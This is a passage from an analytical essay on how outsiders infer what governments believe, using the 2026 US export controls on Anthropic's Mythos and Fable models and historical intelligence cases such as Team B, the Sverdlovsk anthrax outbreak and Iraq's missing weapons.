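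On 30 June, 18 days after his first letter, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models" (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

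The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that the Commerce Department did what the executive order had said the government would not do. Legally this is too strong, because the order said only that its own section on frontier models created no licensing power, and Lutnick relied on export control law instead. But a company that read the order on 2 June would not have expected to need a licence on 12 June.

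### Who decided?

Lutnick signed the letter because his department issues export controls, but he had played only a minor part in the debate about Mythos. Two unnamed White House officials gave a fuller account to the Washington Post, in a report that The Spokesman-Review also ran as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*. Weeks before the letter, the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA were pressing for export controls, while other officials urged caution. After Amazon's warning, officials decided to ask Trump to authorise the controls.

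Transformer attributes the decision to a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including Bessent, David Sacks and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Jassy had warned Bessent, but Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Bessent also clashed with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross wasn't treating the matter as urgent.

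CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with the company afterwards. Anthropic also said it had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. So one part of the government had examined those safeguards before another part reacted to a problem that Amazon had found.

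Two different offices seem to have been behind the limits on OpenAI. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the limits followed concerns from Cairncross's office and the White House science office.

This evidence is shaky. Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything on the public record was secondhand and that much of it came from people with a stake in how the public understood the dispute. The accounts also conflict. One official said Anthropic took days to name some of the organisations using Mythos, while a person close to the company denied that it had withheld a partner's name.

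### Alarm, hostility or bargaining?

The simplest reading is that officials were alarmed about hacking. That reading explains why the security agencies wanted controls before Amazon found anything. Anthropic disputed that Amazon's finding was alarming. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had exposed a few minor, previously known weaknesses that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

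If Anthropic was right that other models, including GPT-5.5, had this ability, officials who simply feared it should have restricted GPT-5.5 too. But they may have misunderstood the technical report and not known this, in which case their fear could still have been sincere.

Officials also worried about who was using Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites a single unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access. These fears are as much about Anthropic's control over its model as about the model's abilities. They would also explain why officials acted against Anthropic and left GPT-5.5 alone.

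Hostility to Anthropic is another explanation. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that suited it. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term never before applied to an American business. One official said of the June order, "They dug their own grave," and complained that Anthropic had ignored the voluntary testing scheme, though officials still had until August to design it. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the decision.

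The government's treatment of OpenAI is the best evidence that hostility toward Anthropic was not the whole explanation. On 17 June Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat across the room. Nine days later OpenAI also had to limit its release. But the government made a request of OpenAI, whereas it gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and warned it of criminal penalties. Alarm may explain why the government intervened in both cases, and hostility why it treated Anthropic more harshly.

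The terms of the withdrawal suggest bargaining. If officials had cared only about Amazon's discovery, a technical fix should have been enough, but Anthropic also had to cooperate on its future models. In ten days the government had gone from inviting companies to share their models to being able to demand it. That doesn't show that anyone planned this, since officials who were frightened in June would also have wanted a say in the next release.

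Suppose an analyst starts with a rough estimate of 50% that senior officials seriously feared the models' hacking abilities. If 20% of governments with that fear would have issued such an order, and 5% of governments without it, he should raise his estimate to 80%. If he thinks dislike of Anthropic could raise the 5% to 10%, his estimate should rise only to about 67%.

### Hacking or AGI?

The June events give much less evidence of what the government believes about AGI. Neither the term nor the idea appears in the executive order, and a model qualifies for early government access only through its "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could do most human work or automate AI research would fall outside the scheme if it was poor at hacking. Biden had told testers to look for the ability to automate AI research in his 2024 memorandum.

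The legal reasons in Lutnick's letter don't reveal much either. According to a law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited a power to control emerging technologies and another to keep American products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. He needed a legal basis, and these powers were available. The letter also covered Canadian and British citizens, which the danger from Chinese spies does not explain.

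On the day of the withdrawal, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. This sounds more like a belief about superintelligence, but an intelligence chief might say the same of hacking tools that could shut down a power grid, and Ratcliffe gave up nothing by making the comparison.

Someone who expects AGI in three years and someone who thinks it impossible could both have supported the June order because the models could already find security holes in software. The order is therefore evidence that its supporters saw a present cyber danger, but it provides very little evidence about whether they expected AGI.

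### When a group can have a belief

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right, with its own beliefs, if its procedures reliably produce consistent positions that guide what it does. The three officials could agree to vote only on the two premises and accept whatever follows from them. The group would then believe that it should act now, and would do so, even though two of the three officials think this is a mistake.

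People routinely rely on group beliefs of this kind. A bank that lends to a government for 30 years relies on a treasury that has kept paying under many ministers, and cares little what the current finance minister thinks of the debt. The loan is hard to explain if we refuse to ascribe commitments to institutions.

Budget forecasters probably come closest to this standard on AI. The OBR and CBO each publish a single central forecast, in which the assumed growth rate has to be consistent with the tax and debt figures. Their staff may disagree about AI, but it makes sense to say that the OBR expects a small boost from it, because the OBR uses the same figure throughout and has to explain any later change.

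The American executive branch did not meet this standard in June 2026. A July 2025 order from Trump set up a programme to export American AI systems to allies, with faster reviews of export licences (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Less than a year later, Lutnick's letter kept the same allies from using two of the best American models.

The Commerce Department's own positions were also inconsistent. Its export bureau had published three opinions since 2009 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and it had asked Congress for power over Chinese companies' remote access to chips. Yet in his letter, Lutnick assumed that the department already had such power over models. The Tribune's *US lifts export controls on Anthropics Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that when he announced the approval of Fable 5, he wrote that his department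 had worked "to ensure alignment across the US Government". His statement suggests that parts of the government had disagreed.

A letter prompted by a phone call is not good evidence of what the NSA believes about hacking. The executive order could have led to a better procedure. If the NSA director decides which models are dangerous by running the same tests on each company's models, his decisions would be good evidence of the agency's views.

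### Whose belief is it?

A sensible rule is to attribute a belief first to the person or office that acted on it, and to the government only when several bodies have acted on it over time. Those bodies should have been free to refuse, because ten departments following one presidential order show the belief of one office at most. Their actions should be spread over time because a single crisis can briefly unite people who disagree. One White House official said that the dispute with Anthropic had united rival officials against a common enemy.

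The rule allows some modest claims about June 2026. Leaders of the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Department probably thought foreign access to Mythos was dangerous, since they pressed for controls for weeks while colleagues resisted. Bessent probably thought the danger to banks was real but manageable, since he raised the alarm and then worked to restore access. Lutnick's signature shows very little about what he thought. One official told the Post that Lutnick was presenting himself as Anthropic's friend while his own department's controls were in force. Trump reportedly authorised the controls but later called fears about AI a hoax.

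By the autumn, it was reasonable to say that the American executive branch as a whole believed in the cyber danger. In its September accord, the White House asked companies to monitor their models for cyberattacks, and the Super Intelligence Force put cybersecurity on its first agenda. These acts aren't fully independent, since everyone involved answered to Trump, but they involved different officials and continued for months after the quarrel with Anthropic. The proposed cut to the civilian cyberdefence agency is evidence against this belief, though budget officials had finished that request by April, the month Anthropic released Mythos.

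The same rule does not support the claim that the United States government expects AGI. Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI, but by the summer there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee. The British government funds one of the world's largest AI testing institutes, while its risk planners assign no probability to AI catastrophe. The institute takes the danger seriously, but it is unproven that the risk planners do.

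The rule is hardest to apply to China, where outsiders often can't tell which office made a decision. Someone told customs officials in January 2026 to keep out H200 chips, but nobody has published who gave the order or whether the planning agency, the industry ministry and the security services agreed with it. But the Communist Party pushes its organisations to follow a single line once the leadership has settled it. A belief that appeared in several Politburo documents and that ministries acted on for years would be easier to attribute to a whole government than any belief inferred from what Washington did in June.

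## How well has this kind of inference worked when it could be checked?

Nobody outside the Chinese and American governments can yet compare what officials do about AI with what they privately expect. For older weapons, inspectors, archives and retired officials later provided some of the evidence needed to check outsiders' judgments. Outsiders who judged governments by their conduct were right about Soviet germ weapons, wrong about Iraq's weapons and partly right about Soviet nuclear forces.

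### Team B

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, and American officials disagreed about why. The intelligence agencies' regular estimates had mostly concluded that Moscow wanted enough weapons to deter an attack. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outsiders see the secret evidence and write a rival assessment. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group, known as Team B. The organisers chose members for their more pessimistic view of Soviet aims and gave them twelve weeks.

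Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), accused the CIA's analysts of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders did too. Pipes later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that Americans had treated the idea of mutual suicide as a scientific axiom.

Team B concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and its best evidence was what they built. The Soviet Union spent about $1 billion a year on civil defence, built shelters in cities and had people practise evacuating them. It had also reinforced more than 700 military sites, about half of them command posts, against nuclear attack. Team B called the civil defence effort "an unmistakable clue" to Soviet thinking, since leaders who expected a nuclear war to destroy their society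 would have little reason to build shelters.

American analysts had long estimated that the Soviet Union spent 6 to 8% of its national income on defence, a share about the same as America's or lower. Then a source who had seen the 1970 Soviet military budget reported that it was twice the American estimate. Team B took this as proof that the armed forces had almost first claim on everything the country produced.

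Pipes made the argument public in July 1977 in his Commentary article *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight & Win a Nuclear War*. That October he told Harvard students that the Soviets would be ahead in almost every aspect of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982 (Gadecki 1977, *U.S. Defense*).

In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that Team B had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the new one, though it agreed that the official estimates needed improvement. But a member of Team B told WGBH that a panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser had reached conclusions very similar to Team B's, and that the panel's work led to PD-59, Carter's 1980 directive on planning for nuclear war.

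### What the generals said later

After 1990 John Hines, a former US Army officer who had analysed Soviet strategy in Washington, interviewed more than 20 former Soviet generals, analysts and industrial managers. He and two colleagues reported the results to the Pentagon in 1995, and he also used the interviews in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995).

The interviews support Team B on one important point, that Soviet leaders wanted superiority. Hines concluded that they had some degree of it by the early 1980s. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, said in January 1977 that his country was not seeking superiority in order to strike first. He was apparently truthful about not seeking to strike first, but misleading about superiority. The build-up was a better guide than his speech to whether Moscow wanted superiority.

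This kind of inference was a poor guide to what Soviet leaders expected from a nuclear war. A Soviet civil defence manual of 1969 claimed that shelters and evacuation could limit deaths to 5–8% of the urban population. But according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), a Defence Ministry study in 1968 had found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In a 1972 exercise, officers told Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when they asked him to press a button, and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

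Shelters fit this gloomy view as well as they fit Team B's. Leaders who thought a war would be ruinous, and that the Americans might start one anyway, had good reason to protect the people they could.

The reinforced command posts and missile silos were even more misleading. The people who favoured deterrence had pushed for them, yet Team B took them as evidence of a plan to fight and win. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976 and the strongest advocate of striking first, opposed spending on reinforcement. He wanted the money to go to more missiles, because a country that strikes first has less need for missiles that can survive an attack. His opponents, including the head of the Academy of Sciences, wanted protected missiles so that the Soviet Union could retaliate and thereby deter an attack. They won the argument at a meeting near Yalta in 1969, though Grechko slowed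 the work for years.

Team B also assumed that Soviet leaders had decided how many missiles they needed. Hines's interviewees said that the arms factories largely decided this for them. One factory director asked Dmitri Ustinov, Grechko's successor, to take a few dozen missiles that the army did not need. When Ustinov asked what he should do with them, the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?", and Ustinov took them. At one time the rocket forces had ten types of missile for the same mission, partly because nobody wanted to offend a design bureau by rejecting its model.

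The doubled spending estimate was ambiguous too. CIA analysts had estimated the Soviet budget by counting weapons and working out what each would cost. They doubled the estimate because Soviet factories were much less efficient than they had assumed, not because they had found twice as many weapons. A government that pays twice as much for the same missiles may be twice as determined, but only if it knows the price. Mikhail Gorbachev recalled in his memoirs that even when he was a Politburo member, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov refused to let him see the state budget. The trend also turned out to be less alarming. In 1981 the CIA's *The Development of Soviet Military Power* emphasised that the Soviet Union had increased its long-range nuclear missiles and bombers nearly sixfold since the mid-1960s. Two years later the agency concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown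 since about 1976, the year of Team B's report.

Soviet officials drew the same kind of inference about America. They saw from satellite photographs that American missile silos were close together and, by Soviet standards, poorly protected. They concluded that the United States must intend to fire first, since it would lose the missiles if it waited. But each side calculated the effects of an attack on silos differently, so the Americans did not think their silos were as vulnerable as the Soviets did. The Soviets weren't entirely wrong, though. As Burr and Savranskaya point out, American war plans included an option to strike first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent.

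Interviews are imperfect evidence because memories fade and generals have a reason to blame the arms industry for an expensive and pointless build-up. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded that industry had set the number of missiles. But some of the most damaging stories about the factories came from Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Communist Party's defence industry department. Hines couldn't check them against the archives, which were still mostly closed for the years after 1963. He had also doubted the war-winning theory since the early 1980s, so the interviews matched what he already expected.

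Many able people misread the Soviet Union because they relied on real evidence, such as Grechko's statements, but treated one faction's view as the government's. In *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's collection of essays on its Soviet analysis, a contributor complains that analysts hardly considered that Soviet plans might partly be a reaction to American ones. Hines found that the Soviets did react to American plans in the quality of their weapons, but much less in the quantity.

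Hines also found that some American strategists had a political motive for describing the Soviets as hard-headed people who were already preparing to fight a nuclear war. These strategists wanted the United States to prepare for one too, which was unpopular to say openly, and this description let them make the case more safely. One senior strategist admitted to Hines that frustration with American policy had affected how enthusiastically he and others promoted this picture.

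Intelligence analysts can still reasonably be accused of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that others think as they do. According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), it continues to distort American assessments of adversaries. But Team B could not work out what Soviet leaders believed just from knowing that they didn't think like Americans.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

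The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. The treaty had no inspections. Over the following years the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines.

American intelligence agencies suspected some of the sites, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals with a military microbiology compound. When the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

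The Soviet account was a sensible alternative explanation. Anthrax infects cattle, people can catch it from meat, and the region had seen outbreaks before. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Richard Nixon to give up American germ weapons, found the account plausible for much of the 1980s.

Meselson's team finally reached Sverdlovsk in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that was downwind of the compound on 2 April 1979. Sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Tainted meat could have killed people wherever in the city it was sold, so the deaths would have been extremely unlikely to follow the path of the wind. Little other evidence in these cases distinguishes so clearly between two explanations.

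By then other evidence had appeared. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western agencies had thought. British and American inspectors visited several sites in 1991, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the outbreak had a military cause. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later estimated that around 60,000 people had worked on germ weapons.

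The buildings and the outbreak correctly indicated that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, despite the treaty and the denials. But they did not show why Moscow had broken its promise. Alibek said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was running a secret programme. In fact Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 and turned some of its laboratories over to cancer research. Alibek changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found them abandoned or put to other uses. Until then, Soviet officials had dismissed the true American claim, even though the United States had given up laboratories to act on it, apparently because they could not believe that a rival would give up such weapons.

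### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War it had to let United Nations inspectors find and destroy what remained. For years, guards held inspectors at gates and officials hid documents. Iraq also denied having made biological weapons until 1995, when a senior official defected and it could no longer keep up the lie. Meanwhile, sanctions were costing Iraq an enormous amount of oil revenue.

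Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors looked like a costly signal of guilt, because if Saddam Hussein had nothing to hide, he could have let them in, ended the sanctions and become rich. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

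Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for the weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that the stockpiles did not exist. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991, had not restarted its nuclear programme and had abandoned its biological one in the mid-1990s. Saddam hoped to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended. In the meantime he had to persuade the United Nations that he had disarmed, but according to Duelfer's report he also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have the weapons. Chemical weapons had helped Iraq hold off Iran's much larger army during their war of 1980 to 1988.

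Saddam Hussein also had more ordinary reasons to obstruct the inspectors. Iraq had destroyed many of the weapons secretly and without proper records, so it couldn't prove that they were gone. Some inspectors had worked with foreign intelligence services that wanted to overthrow him, so he had good reason to keep inspectors away from his palaces and bodyguards.

Even Saddam Hussein's late attempts to comply with the UN made him look guilty. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played the Security Council a recording of Iraqi officers discussing the removal of the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Kevin Woods and two colleagues, who studied captured records and interviewed Iraqi commanders for the US military, concluded in 2006 that the officers had been trying to make sure that Iraq obeyed the UN.

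Historians still disagree about how much Saddam was bluffing. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has used Iraqi records to argue that confusion mattered more than bluffing. In her account, officials who had lied for years were afraid to reveal what they had concealed, and Saddam could not always get them to follow his orders to cooperate. If she is right, Duelfer also overestimated how much of the obstruction was strategic.

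Robert Jervis, who had distinguished signals from indices, studied the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. He didn't think political pressure was the main cause, since intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had such weapons. He thought the analysts' conclusion was reasonable but far too confident. The truth would have sounded far-fetched in 2002, and better methods would have made the analysts less certain but wouldn't have led them to the opposite conclusion.

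To illustrate his point with invented numbers, suppose an analyst starts with a 50% estimate that Iraq has weapons, and thinks it would obstruct inspectors with probability 90% if it had them and 10% if it did not. The obstruction then raises the analyst's estimate to 90%. If the analyst had considered other explanations for it, such as Iran, spies and lost records, he might have raised the 10% to 60%, and his estimate would have risen only to 60%. He would still have thought that Iraq probably had weapons, but the case for war would have looked much weaker.

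Jervis also criticised the analysts for ignoring the absence of evidence. Between November 2002 and March 2003, UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections, some at places that Western agencies had suggested, and found no stockpiles. If Iraq had been hiding weapons, the chance of finding nothing might have been 30%. An analyst who had thought it 60% likely that Iraq was hiding weapons should then have lowered that estimate to about 31%. Officials in Washington instead took the failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them.

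Team B had reasoned similarly in 1976. It could not find a new Soviet system for detecting American submarines and, given how much Moscow was spending on the problem, suggested that one might already be in secret use. Secrecy can explain why a search fails, but if finding a system would raise an analyst's estimate of the chance that it exists, not finding it has to lower that estimate at least a little.

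### What leaders notice

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare how leaders and intelligence agencies judged adversaries. It covers British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. Leaders relied on vivid personal evidence, above all meetings with the other side's leader, while intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities. Yarhi-Milo calls this selective attention, and found that it explained the cases better than theories in which observers judge an adversary mainly by its costly actions or military strength.

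Yarhi-Milo told *Princeton Alumni Weekly* in a Q&A that leaders often ignored their own experts. Neville Chamberlain wrongly concluded that he could rely on Adolf Hitler's word after meeting him in September 1938. But Ronald Reagan, after several meetings with Gorbachev, rightly trusted him sooner than many American analysts did. Hines similarly found that defence secretaries and national security advisers of the 1970s read Soviet intentions better than their own analysts, although he attributed this to common sense, a close look at the raw data and a few good specialists.

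Yarhi-Milo's finding complicates the idea that costly acts persuade. A government can spend billions to show restraint, but the other side's president may judge it by a dinner conversation instead. Its missiles may also alarm the other side's analysts, even if its own leaders never especially wanted them.

### When was conduct the better guide?

In Sverdlovsk, inferring from conduct worked better than trusting official statements because the evidence came from the weapon itself. The anthrax spread as it would from a leak, and Soviet officials could lie about the cause but couldn't change where people had died. In Iraq, analysts had little evidence of the weapons and a great deal about how officials behaved around inspectors, which many motives could explain. The Soviet missile case fell between these two. Satellites could count the silos accurately, so nobody was badly wrong about how many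 there were, but the silos would have looked the same whether the Soviet Union wanted to win a war, deter one or keep a factory open.

The worst errors came from explanations that nobody had listed. Team B considered and rejected the idea that Soviet leaders might be defensive, but in its report it did not consider that they might be buying missiles to avoid laying off workers. An analyst can weigh the evidence perfectly and still be far too confident if the true explanation is missing. The identification problem is therefore worse in practice than in the decision model, where the analyst at least knows which quantities are unknown.

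AI policy has something in common with all three cases. As in the Soviet missile industry, companies with their own reasons to keep building produce much of the visible activity, and Americans who describe China's ambitions often want to change policy in Washington. As with germ weapons, the same facilities can serve harmless and dangerous purposes, and a government could hide some of its work. As with Iraq, governments address several audiences at once. When Beijing turns away Nvidia's chips, it may be sending a message to Washington, to Huawei and to its own internet companies, and an outsider who considers only one of these audiences will be too sure of the reason. Analysts who see no giant Chinese cluster may also be tempted to conclude that one must be hidden. Inferences about AGI are harder to check, however, because outsiders cannot search for an official's expectations as Duelfer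 searched Iraq for weapons, and some officials may never have formed any.
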